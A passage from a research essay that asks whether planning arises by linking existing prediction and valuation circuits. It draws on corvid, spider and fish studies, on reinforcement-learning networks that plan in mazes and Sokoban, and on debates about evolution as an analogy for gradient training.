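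Suppose that good food is worth 6, the small piece of food is worth 2 and the learning rate is 0.2, as in Lind's simulation. For simplicity, all learned values start at zero and actions carry no penalty. The first time the raven trades a bottle cap for food, the sight of the person holding out a hand gains a value of 1.2, but picking up the cap gains nothing. On the second trade, picking up the cap leads to that sight, which now has value, so the value of picking up the cap rises to 0.24. After six trades it is 2.07, more than the value of the small piece of food. The real ravens had at least 35 such trades before the tests, by which point the value would be almost 6.

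The simulated ravens therefore take the cap and refuse the small reward, which looks like self-control. They also outperformed the simulated apes, as real ravens did real apes, because the ravens had more training and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. With the stones, the real ravens did better than the simulated ones. A simpler learner without w failed, since picking up a stone or a cap never brings food directly. Researchers who rule out only this simpler kind of learning have not ruled out associative learning in general.

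Lind's simulations show only that the ravens could have succeeded without planning. He also points out that they kept getting food rewards throughout the tests, so they could keep learning which objects led to food. Testing without rewards, as in outcome devaluation, would avoid this problem.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, a team that included both supporters and critics of animal planning, designed an experiment to address this objection (*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, 2020). Crows first learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each on a different apparatus. Then, for one minute, a crow saw one apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, out of sight of the apparatus, it chose one of five items, and ten minutes after that it could go back and use the item.

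The crows learned this routine with the stick, so a bird that preferred the most rewarded tool would have kept taking sticks. In the test trials, the crows needed the stone or the hook, depending on which apparatus they had just seen. Three of the four crows chose correctly on nine, seven and seven of ten trials, and the fourth on three. Guessing would give about two. The first three birds were still above chance when the researchers assumed that they had ignored the two items that were not tools.

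A fixed value for each tool cannot explain these choices, but a conditional association might. Each crow had already learned that the stone went with one apparatus and the hook with another, so remembering the apparatus could lead it to choose the matching tool without imagining that the apparatus would return. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely but do not rule it out. They suggest testing this by removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that was planning should then take a piece of apple instead of a useless tool.

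Results from jays are also mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that scrub jays hid food where they expected to get none the next morning, but Canada jays did not. Eurasian jays seemed to prepare for a future need that differed from their current one. This is a demanding test, and an animal that fails it may still be able to plan. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail a similar test, although rats respond to changes in an outcome's current value.

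If corvids do plan, either the common ancestor of birds and mammals could already plan more than 300 million years ago or the two lineages evolved planning separately. In either case, planning would not require a mammalian neocortex, because birds do not have one. Bennett allows for this, since planning could have originated in early mammals without being unique to them. Mugan and MacIver report that planning in birds also depends on interaction between the hippocampus and a region that functions like the prefrontal cortex. If both lineages evolved planning separately from the same older parts, that would be good evidence that evolution assembled it from existing circuits, because it would have linked similar circuits twice.

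### Detours by jumping spiders

*Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often by a roundabout path. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which it started on top of a tower and could see two raised walkways. One led to lures made from dead spiders and the other to dead leaves. Shallow water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the lures, it had to climb down and walk directly away from them.

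In a related experiment with fifteen species of jumping spider, one path led to prey (a dead spider) and the other to an empty box. Once a spider had climbed down, it could no longer see or smell the prey, but all fifteen species chose the path to it more often than chance. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* interprets this as evidence that the spiders kept a plan of action in memory.

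A simpler process might be enough. From the tower, a spider could trace the path to the prey with its eyes, then head for the start of that path. According to the review, the spiders seemed fixed on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. They would still have chosen a route in advance, but only one path led to prey, so they did not need to compare the values of two outcomes. An experiment with a large prey item on a long path and a small one on a short path would test whether they can make that comparison.

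Spiders have no hippocampus or striatum. If they plan, they do it with circuits that evolved separately from those of vertebrates, although the same review argues that working memory goes back to a common ancestor. Octopuses and cuttlefish could provide another independent case, since brains appear separately in molluscs, arthropods and the ancestors of vertebrates in Cisek's family tree. Such cases could show that planning can evolve in more than one way, but researchers would learn little from them about the order of events in vertebrates unless they could also identify the older uses of the circuits involved.

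Researchers' opinions on these spiders depend partly on their starting assumptions. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that these assumptions should take account of a species' brain and way of life instead of always favouring the simplest explanation. *Portia* has excellent vision, relatively large learning centres and varied prey, so complex cognition would not be surprising. These traits are a reason to test *Portia* for planning, but they do not show that it plans.

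### Missing tests in fish and reptiles

Bennett's sequence depends on early vertebrates having maps but not simulation, and living fish and reptiles are the best guide to whether they did. Mugan and MacIver describe evidence that reptiles have maps, but less evidence that they plan. Many reptiles live on land and see well, so on the visual-range theory they should have gained much from planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest that small brains and slower neural computation in cold-blooded animals may have prevented them from planning. But researchers have designed most tests of planning for rats, primates and corvids, so the weaker evidence for planning in reptiles could partly reflect which species have been tested.

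The recordings from fish have similar gaps. Yang and colleagues captured only two images of the brain per second, so their method could reveal a map but would miss a sequence as fast as a theta sweep. Earlier recordings from freely moving adult fish missed the place cells that were later discovered, having sampled less than 1 per cent of the cells in the telencephalon, so a failure to find such cells does not prove they are absent.

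A devaluation test would be a practical place to start. Experimenters could train a lizard or a goldfish to push one paddle for one food and another paddle for a different food, then devalue one of the foods. A learner that keeps a separate tally for each food could also pass this test, so the animal would also need to solve a new detour on its first attempt.

If lizards passed both tests, the common ancestor of mammals and birds might already have been able to plan, and corvids would no longer be likely to have evolved planning separately. If goldfish passed too, planning might go back about 450 million years, as far back as the evidence for place cells. The valuation circuits could still be older, because lampreys have circuits with the same basic layout, but these comparisons could no longer show that maps came before planning.

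## Networks trained by gradient descent: planning from supplied parts and without them

Researchers can choose what an artificial network starts with and save copies of it throughout training. They could therefore observe directly whether the parts it uses to plan existed before it could plan, whereas nobody can test the common ancestor of fish and mammals.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each step of gradient descent changes every weight θ in proportion to its effect on the network's error E:

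θ ← θ − η × ∂E/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step. When a network learns from reward, there is no correct answer to compare its action with. Training instead makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely if it led to less.

In a recurrent network, the activity at one moment is part of the input at the next, so the network can carry information forward in time. Its weights change slowly, over many rounds of training, while its activity changes from moment to moment. A trained network can therefore adapt to a new maze with its weights fixed.

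In some experiments the designers build most of a planner and leave training to complete it. In others they build none of it.

### A network that can choose to imagine

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network that could spend time on an imagined journey, called a rollout. They compared it with 94 people who played the same maze game online. Each maze was a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden goal, and a player who left by one edge re-entered at the opposite one. Once the player had found the goal, the game moved them to a random square, and they had to find their way back. Players repeated this as often as they could in 20 seconds, then got a new maze.

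The network had 100 recurrent units. At each step it received its location, the positions of the walls, its last action and reward, and the time elapsed. It produced a probability for each action, an estimate of future reward, and predictions of its next location and the goal's location. A real move took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, and a rollout took 120.

In a rollout, the network samples a move from its own action probabilities, predicts where the move would lead and uses the predicted location as its next input. It repeats this for up to eight moves, stopping early if it predicts that it has reached the goal. It then resumes from its real location, with the list of imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal as extra inputs.

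A rollout is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose a wrong turn adds two moves, or 800 milliseconds. Since a rollout takes 120 milliseconds, it must reduce the chance of that wrong turn by more than 15 percentage points.

The network trained for eight million episodes, with mazes drawn from about 270 million possible ones, so most of the mazes in later tests were new to it. The researchers then froze the weights. By then the network was running a rollout on about 30 per cent of its steps.

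The researchers measured how a rollout affected the next choice by comparing rollouts that started from the same maze, location and internal activity. The network was more likely to make a rollout's first move if the rollout had reached the goal, and less likely if it had failed. Return trips got shorter as the researchers forced the network to run more rollouts beforehand, up to at least 15. This improvement was much smaller when they set the feedback from the rollouts to zero, so extra processing time explains little of it. The network also earned less reward when they forbade rollouts, or kept the same number but ran them at random times.

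The network's weights stayed fixed in these tests, so imagined experience altered only its current activity, which was enough to affect the next move. In Dyna, by contrast, imagined experience alters stored values. The network also simulates only one path at a time. Jensen and colleagues expect each rollout to shift the network's preferences before the next begins, rather than the network storing several paths and comparing them, but they did not test this.

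### How well the network matches people and rats

People thought for longer when they were further from the goal and before the first move of each trip, and the network ran more rollouts in the same situations. When the researchers made the network follow each person's moves, its probability of running a rollout correlated with the person's thinking time (r = 0.19). Distance to the goal alone predicted thinking time better (r = 0.27), and controlling for distance reduced the network's correlation to 0.07. That is reliably above chance but corresponds to only about half of one per cent of the variation in thinking time. People also played well after reading the instructions, whereas the network needed millions of episodes.

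The researchers also reanalysed hippocampal recordings from three rats in an arena with movable walls. When a replay reached the home well without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the first step of the replay 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for other replays. The two rates did not differ significantly when the rat could not know where the next reward would be.

As in the earlier arena experiment, the rats might have been replaying paths they had already chosen. To test this, the researchers compared replays within series that occurred while the rat stayed still. The third replay was more likely than the first to reach the goal (p = 0.009). This would happen if each replay improved the rat's plan, but also if rats tended to stop after a successful replay, because the early replays in a long series would then mostly be failures. In the eight-arm maze, replay hardly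 predicted the next choice, which remains evidence against replay having a general role in choosing.

The network's designers supplied a good deal of the planner.

| Supplied by the designers | Learned in training |
|---|---|
| The routine for running a rollout | Which moves lead where, and where the goal is |
| The input that reports the result of a rollout | How to use that report |
| The time that moves and rollouts take | When a rollout is worth its time |
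| The requirement to predict locations | Action probabilities and estimates of future reward |

One part of the network serves two purposes. Training did not adjust the weights to make rollouts informative, so the imagined moves came from action probabilities that training had shaped for real moves. But the designers arranged this reuse, provided the link between prediction and choice from the first episode, and trained everything together. Setting the feedback to zero shows that the link matters in the finished network, but neither part had an earlier use that training could have built on.

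Networks also ran more rollouts early in training and relied on them less as they gained experience, much as rats shift from planning to habit. Smaller networks often ran more rollouts than larger ones, presumably because they were less able to produce a good move immediately.

### Replay without a rollout routine

In *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) did not supply a routine for imagining. Their agent had two recurrent modules, one representing the hippocampus and the other the prefrontal cortex. They first trained the hippocampal module on random wandering, to predict the next location and reward and to remember the last ten rewards. They then froze it and trained the prefrontal module and the connection between the two modules to earn reward. The modules could exchange signals only when the agent received a reward and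 stopped moving.

The agent had to visit a checkpoint for a small reward before going on to a goal for a larger one. When the researchers moved the checkpoint, the agent found the new route without changing its weights. During the pauses, activity in the hippocampal module tended to move between neighbouring locations, as in replay. This tendency was weaker in a version without the first stage of training. Over time, the sequences covered the new shortcut more often, as they had in a similar experiment with rats.

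The agent earned less when the researchers replaced the signals from the hippocampal module with noise or zeros. Replacing the signals sent to that module made no difference. An agent retrained with only one step of communication took longer to find the moved checkpoint.

In this case a predictor learned before it was connected to a system for choosing, as the assembly hypothesis requires. But the designers set that order and supplied the connection. The predictor had also learned about rewards, so it was not a neutral map. The prefrontal module had never made choices without the connection.

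It is also doubtful that the agent was planning. Shuffling the order of the signals within a pause hardly affected its performance, which would be surprising if the agent were following an imagined path from start to finish. The signals contained information about where the reward was, so they may have worked mainly as a reminder of its location.

Other networks produce replay-like sequences without using them to choose anything. Wang and colleagues describe two examples. In work by Krishna and colleagues, a network trained to cope with noisy input later reactivated its past experience when it had no task. A model by Levenstein and colleagues generated realistic paths offline, but only if it had recurrent connections, received head-direction signals and had learned to predict several steps ahead. Both results support the idea that replay can be a by-product of learning to represent or predict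 the world.

### Prediction that only helps learning

In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023), a network learns to predict but doesn't use its predictions to choose actions. An encoder turns an image of an eight-by-eight grid into a short list of numbers. One module uses this list to estimate the value of each action and selects the network's actions. Another uses it to predict what the list will be after the next move. Gradient descent reduces the errors of both modules together, so both shape the encoder.

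All the networks learned to find a hidden reward if they were large enough, but those that also learned to predict needed less training. The advantage was greatest in small networks. Without the prediction objective, a small encoder tended to give different places very similar codes, which made it hard for the value module to assign them different values. Learning to predict helped keep the codes distinct and made them reflect the grid's layout.

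When Fang and Stachenfeld moved the reward, networks that had learned to predict more than one step ahead adapted faster. When they scrambled which squares connected to which, learning to predict was a disadvantage. Prediction also stopped helping as the results of moves became more random.

Units in the prediction module resembled hippocampal cells. Many responded in one part of the grid, as place cells do, and such units were much rarer in networks that had not learned to predict. On a circular track, the units' preferred locations shifted backwards with experience and gathered near the reward. Fang and Stachenfeld conclude that a predictive system like the hippocampus can be useful without supporting planning.

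This supports the claim that prediction is useful even without planning. Units that look like place cells and carry information about reward can develop in a network that never looks ahead, so finding such units in recordings is weaker evidence of planning than researchers might assume. The network has a predictor and a valuer but does not plan, which makes it a starting point for testing linkage. Fang and Stachenfeld did not connect the predictor to the choice of action.

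### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a general recurrent network on the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a separate world model. Later work used a version with three layers that run three times before each move.

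The network's behaviour suggested planning. It solved more puzzles when the researchers made it wait at the start, which gave it extra rounds of processing but no new information. Computations other than planning could also benefit from extra time, so later researchers looked inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's movements. Both were much more accurate than probes given only the picture of the puzzle. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of processing, forwards from the boxes and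 backwards from the targets, and changed when they ran into an obstacle.

The researchers also designed puzzles in which the obvious first push put a box on a target but blocked a corridor to another box. With no waiting steps, the network solved at least half of the puzzles with the shortest corridors. It needed three waiting steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors, as we would expect if it was extending a route back from the far end.

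A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plans. They took the pattern of activity that a probe associated with a direction, or with never using a square, and added it to the network's activity at chosen squares. The network normally took the shorter of two routes. Altering the final layer made it walk the longer route in 98.8 per cent of tests and push a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength did so in about 28 and 4 per cent of tests, respectively.

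Those puzzles were specially designed. On standard hard ones, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, changed the direction of a box as intended about half the time. Many of the failed changes would have pushed a box into a position that made the puzzle unsolvable. When the researchers counted a success in any direction that avoided an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

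### How the finished network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans to the weights that produce them. Each layer holds 32 maps of the grid, called channels. In some channels, high activity at a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. They identified 59 "path channels", which hold parts of a planned path. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

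The network builds a route in several steps:

1. Connections from the picture activate short stretches of path beside boxes and targets.
2. Other connections copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, or turn a corner if the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

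The copying connections form part of a world model because they encode where a push moves a box. When the researchers made them 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids.

The network favours short routes because they join up sooner, and it does not measure their length. If each end of a path grows by two squares per round of processing, a route of 8 squares joins up after two rounds and a route of 16 squares after four, by which time the shorter route may already have suppressed it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The reward in training included a small penalty for every step, but the activity along a path does not represent that penalty.

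The network represents more than one possible route and selects between them, but it is unclear whether this is planning if planning requires comparing the values of predicted outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the activity in the path channels as similar to a stored value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the stronger activity determines the choice. In their earlier 2024 paper, they looked for a value attached to each complete plan, did not find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans. The two findings are compatible if routes compete at individual squares and no part of the network scores whole routes.

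This arrangement supports the rival hypothesis. The same activity represents where a box would go and how strongly the network favours sending it there, so no separate evaluator reads a map. Selecting a route can be partly separated from constructing the candidates. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, removing the connections through which the directions suppress each other left both routes active, so the network could still construct the candidates but could no longer select one.

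Even here, the designers supplied a network that applies the same weights at every square and keeps its activity in the layout of the grid, which makes it easy to extend a path from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general network can learn to plan in any environment.

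*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the prefrontal circuit that fills in the steps to a goal also contains the layout of the world, as in the Sokoban network. Groups of neurons represent each combination of place and future time step, so 16 places and 8 time steps would give 128 combinations. Connections support sequences that the layout allows, such as being at the junction now and in the left arm one step later. The activity settles into a complete route, so the circuit does not have to score imagined routes one at a time. In the same study, recurrent networks trained by gradient descent on tasks that need planning developed the same kind of representation and connections.

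### What appears first in training

A trained network can contain a predictor, a valuer and a link between them even if the link didn't form last. Gradient descent changes all the trainable weights at once, so the three could have developed together. To show that training assembled planning from existing parts, researchers would have to find that one part was already improving the network's performance before the link formed.

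Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban network for 250 million steps of play and examined checkpoints, or saved copies, from every million steps of the first 50 million. The probes became accurate early in this period. At about the same time, the network began to improve its plans when it had to wait, and to solve more puzzles than it did without waiting. The network gained more from the extra time at checkpoints where the probes could read its plans more accurately.

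In the separate network Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew slightly for hard puzzles, levelling off at about 200 million steps, and slowly declined for medium ones. The researchers suspect that the network was learning to recognize when it needed more time. The trained network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster than usual during these detours, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early detours.

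These results show when planning appeared, but not whether its parts came first, because the probes decode the network's future moves, which prediction, valuation and selection produce together. The probes may also have improved partly because the network's play became less erratic, making its moves easier to predict.

The connections that Taufeeque and colleagues identified would allow a better test. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure the connections that start a path, extend it and choose between directions, then disable each kind and see which puzzles the network could no longer solve. The connections that start a path might already help when a box is one push from its target, before the network can extend a path. In that case, training would have built the planner partly from something that was already useful. If none of the connections helped until all of them were present,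 that would suggest the planner had developed as a unit. Even the first result would not be enough to support the assembly hypothesis unless the earlier parts included both a predictor and a valuer.

A network like Fang and Stachenfeld's would allow a direct test of linkage. Researchers could train the predictor and the value module as before, freeze both, and train only a new connection that passes predicted states to the value module before each choice. They would then move a reward or block a path and compare the network's first choices with those of a copy whose predictor had never been trained. If only the network with the trained predictor chose correctly, linking two parts that already had other uses would have produced planning. This result would not show that gradient descent forms such a link when nobody provides a place for it.

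## What carries over from evolution to gradient training

The case for using evolution as a guide to trained networks starts from the claim that evolution produced planning through small changes, each of which helped the animals that carried it. Gradient training also works by small steps, each of which improves a network's performance, so the argument goes that it can produce planning in the same way.

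The Sokoban networks show that gradient training can produce something close to planning. We don't yet know whether it does so in the same way as evolution, by linking parts that were useful earlier.

The premise about evolution is plausible but unproven. Comparisons between species can show that a circuit is old, but not that every change between an early map and a planning brain was useful at the time. The premise about training is roughly true, but it leaves open whether a series of small improvements leads from a given network to a planner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this reachability in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They point out that when a network learns to search among options for itself, the search might not improve performance until much of its machinery is in place, in which case small steps would be unlikely to find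 it.

### Useful intermediates in digital organisms

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much intermediate steps matter by evolving computer programs. Each population began with identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions. A program that performed a logic operation on strings of 0s and 1s ran faster, so it left more copies.

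The researchers rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two strings match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the populations rewarded for everything. They still failed, because selection did not preserve the simpler operations that EQU could build on. No particular simpler operation was essential, though. By analogy, evolution might have reached planning from several starting points, such as a map for finding the way home or a memory of which smells precede food.

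EQU reused older code. In one population studied closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler operations. But in 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler operation, whereas the hippocampus still stores memories in animals that plan. Evolution can therefore build on useful intermediates without leaving the separable parts that the assembly hypothesis requires.

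Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature with useful precursors. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such precursors. That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't show that planning had useful precursors. However, the experimenters did not always have to reward each intermediate ability explicitly. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, report that later digital organisms evolved a way to count their steps, although counting was only indirectly related to fitness.

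### The same pattern in trained networks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a very similar result with gradient descent. They trained networks to determine whether a set of binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. Each of four small tasks used its own four digits, and one large task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the large one. None of the 40 trained on the large task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

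A network with two hidden layers could solve the small tasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the large task, though more slowly, so the small tasks must also help in some other way. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know how strong such effects are in realistic tasks.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, give a mathematical account of why intermediates help. Suppose every input x is either 1 or −1, and a network has to learn this sum:

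x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

Each term adds one input to the term before it. In their experiment, the network learned the terms in order of length. The same network learned nothing useful when it was trained on only the last term, because a product of ten inputs gives gradient descent almost no indication of which inputs matter. They also proved that a certain class of networks can learn, in a reasonable time, any function with enough steps of this kind.

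An experiment on finding paths is closer to planning. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a list of connections forming a star and asked for the path from the centre to a particular tip. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never found the right path, so it never received a reward, the gradient was zero and its weights did not change. Three methods designed for cases like this also failed.

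The model eventually solved the hard stars when half of its training examples were easier ones with five branches of five points. Other easy examples didn't help. When they had two long branches, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. When they had five very short branches, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to go back and try another branch. So an intermediate task can be useful in itself without helping the model learn the harder one. It helps only if it trains something that the harder task also requires.

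Having all the parts may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could already solve certain algebra problems one at a time. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of these problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem, only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. This conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that combining skills is hard because a model trained on single skills seldom meets the situations that arise in the middle of a chain, where it must use one skill's result in another, and because its errors accumulate with every step. A network could likewise have a good predictor and a good valuer and still not learn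 to pass the predictor's output to the valuer.

### When training would strengthen a link

A small example, with invented numbers, shows when gradient training would connect a predictor to a choice. Suppose a network gives each action a score:

score = habit + w × value of the predicted outcome

The weight w is the link. When w is zero, the network acts from habit alone. There are two actions, left and right, and the network chooses left with a probability p that rises with the difference between their scores (a logistic function of that difference). If w increases slightly, the average reward changes at this rate:

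slope = average of p(1 − p) × (R_left − R_right) × (V_left − V_right)

R is the reward an action would actually bring, and V is the value of its predicted outcome. Suppose food is in the left arm of a maze on half the trials and in the right arm on the others, and a cue at the start shows which. Food gives a reward of 1 and an empty arm gives 0. The network has no habitual preference for either arm, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25.

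When the valuer prefers food, the product of the two differences is 1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time therefore gives a slope of 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1.

| How often the predictor is right | Values given to food and an empty arm | Slope on w, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
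| 70 per cent | 1 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 90 per cent | 1 and 0 | 0.20 |

Training strengthens the link only if prediction and valuation together already carry some information about which action is better. A good predictor with a useless valuer gives no slope, and neither does a good valuer with a useless predictor. (If the valuer preferred empty arms, the slope would be negative. Training would then make w negative, and the network would still come to choose the food.)

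While the link's weight w is exactly zero, the predictor and valuer have no effect on the network's choices, so rewards for those choices cannot improve either one through the link. They have to learn from something else, such as errors in predicting the next location, much as the brain circuits used in planning first evolved for other uses under the assembly hypothesis.

But training rarely starts from exactly zero. If w starts at 0.01, rewards train the predictor and valuer about a hundredth as strongly as they would if w were 1. Any improvement in the parts then increases the slope on w, and a larger w trains the parts faster, so all three could grow together from almost nothing, as in the rival hypothesis. Abbe and colleagues do start the method they analyse with every weight at zero, but they add small disturbances during training to keep the network from getting stuck where the slope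 is flat. Gradient descent can therefore link parts that already work or develop the parts and the link together, though the link would form faster if the parts already worked.

The link also forms more slowly when the network already has good habits. If the network has learned a direct response to the cue and already picks the right arm 99 per cent of the time, p(1 − p) falls to about 0.01. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the slope is then about 0.008 instead of 0.2. Links should therefore form most readily when situations are too varied for habits to cover.

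Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point with a simple model. Suppose training can do a total amount of work P, spread over N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do an amount x of searching for itself uses up f(x) of that work, and what remains goes into habits. The work available for each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search uses 500 of it and adds 10 in each situation. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 per situation, while building the search provides 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 situations, habits alone provide 10, while building the search provides 5 + 10 = 15. More varied situations therefore favour a network that searches. The same pressure could have acted on animals, although Hubinger and colleagues say their model rests on many questionable simplifications.

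Reducing the problem to a single weight w also leaves out much of the difficulty. The example assumes that the network already predicts the outcome of each action before taking it and has a route from those predictions to the valuer. A real network may have to learn the whole procedure, and learning only half of it might not improve the network's choices at all.

### Where the two processes differ

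Evolution has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent computes which way to change every weight. In the example, a slope of 0.1 raises w at the next step. Natural selection is also wasteful in ways that engineers can avoid. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) mentions that evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably been lethal and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. Assembly is therefore easier for gradient training than for evolution when even a weak link helps.

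Linking existing circuits is harder when the link helps only after a harmful change. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the last step depended on the mutation just before it, which had been harmful when it appeared. One of those mutations had cut the program's fitness by more than half. Evolution could get past this because a few damaged programs survived long enough to mutate again. Gradient descent takes somewhat noisy steps, so performance can fall for a while, but it would not usually carry a single network through such a large drop.

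Gene duplication gives evolution another advantage. One copy of a gene can keep its old job while the other changes, and separate tissues can use the same genes differently. Digital organisms could also grow, and the first programs to perform EQU had up to 356 instructions. Most networks have a fixed number of weights, and training on a new task changes weights that older tasks use. When Michaud and colleagues tried to remove one skill from a network while keeping another, they often found the two entangled in the same neurons. This sharing makes it harder for gradient training to keep a predictor and a valuer separate. Linking them may be easier, though, because a densely connected network already has most of the necessary connections. We still expect trained planners to be harder to separate into parts than animal ones.

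The two processes also differ in how they assign credit for success. Natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves over its whole life. It favours a slightly better memory for places only if the memory increases that total despite the burden of the extra tissue. A network that learns to predict its next observation gets a correction at every step, whether or not the prediction ever helps it act. This makes planning easier to assemble, because designers can make prediction useful in its own right by including prediction errors in the training loss. However, a prediction loss doesn't train a component that evaluates outcomes, and the advantage shrinks when a network gets feedback only on its final result. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that success at the end doesn't show which intermediate steps were responsible, and that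 later steps can make up for earlier mistakes.

The last difference is that evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain grows and learns, whereas gradient training usually changes the weights of one network. The animal learns the rest from experience. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which the genome changes only once. A mutation that extended nerve fibres from a predictive region to a valuation region could therefore be useful even if the fibres carried nothing useful at first, provided each animal learned to use them. Gradient training usually does not design a learning process for later networks, so it has to build both the link and the signals it carries.

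Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution also favours general methods such as planning because DNA has to specify the brain indirectly. A method for finding routes takes less information to specify than the right turn at every junction. A large network can store many of those turns in its weights, so in this respect planning is harder for gradient training to assemble, at least where such habits are good enough. Designers can add some of the pressure towards planning by penalising complexity or varying the tasks, but a penalty on computing time would favour habits instead.

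### The dispute over evolution as a precedent

Most of the debate about evolution as a guide to AI concerns what goals advanced systems will have or how suddenly they will improve. Only part of it is relevant to how planning arises.

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a process that searched for good animals and produced some that search for good actions. Those animals acquired goals of their own, so people, for instance, may decide to have no children. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen, but they do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. The comparison is sound as a proof of possibility, because a blind process of small changes did produce animals that plan.

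Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that training is better compared to what an animal learns in its lifetime than to evolution. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, so engineers take the place of evolution. He argues that automated search is a good way to build programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. He expects people to design learning algorithms, because these are fairly simple but take a lot of compute.

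If Byrnes is right, the closest biological comparison to training is a young animal learning to use the circuits it was born with. We would then learn little about training from the order in which those circuits evolved. The comparison fits networks whose designers supply a routine for imagining journeys that training then tunes. It fits the Sokoban networks less well, because nobody wrote their planning procedure. But those networks plan only within one game, and Byrnes is concerned with systems that can learn almost anything.

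Pope objects to using evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. He argues that human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Before then, each generation learned a great deal and lost nearly all of it at death. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning between small adjustments, so Pope argues that they should not expect the same jump. He concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution and the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to cite evolution.

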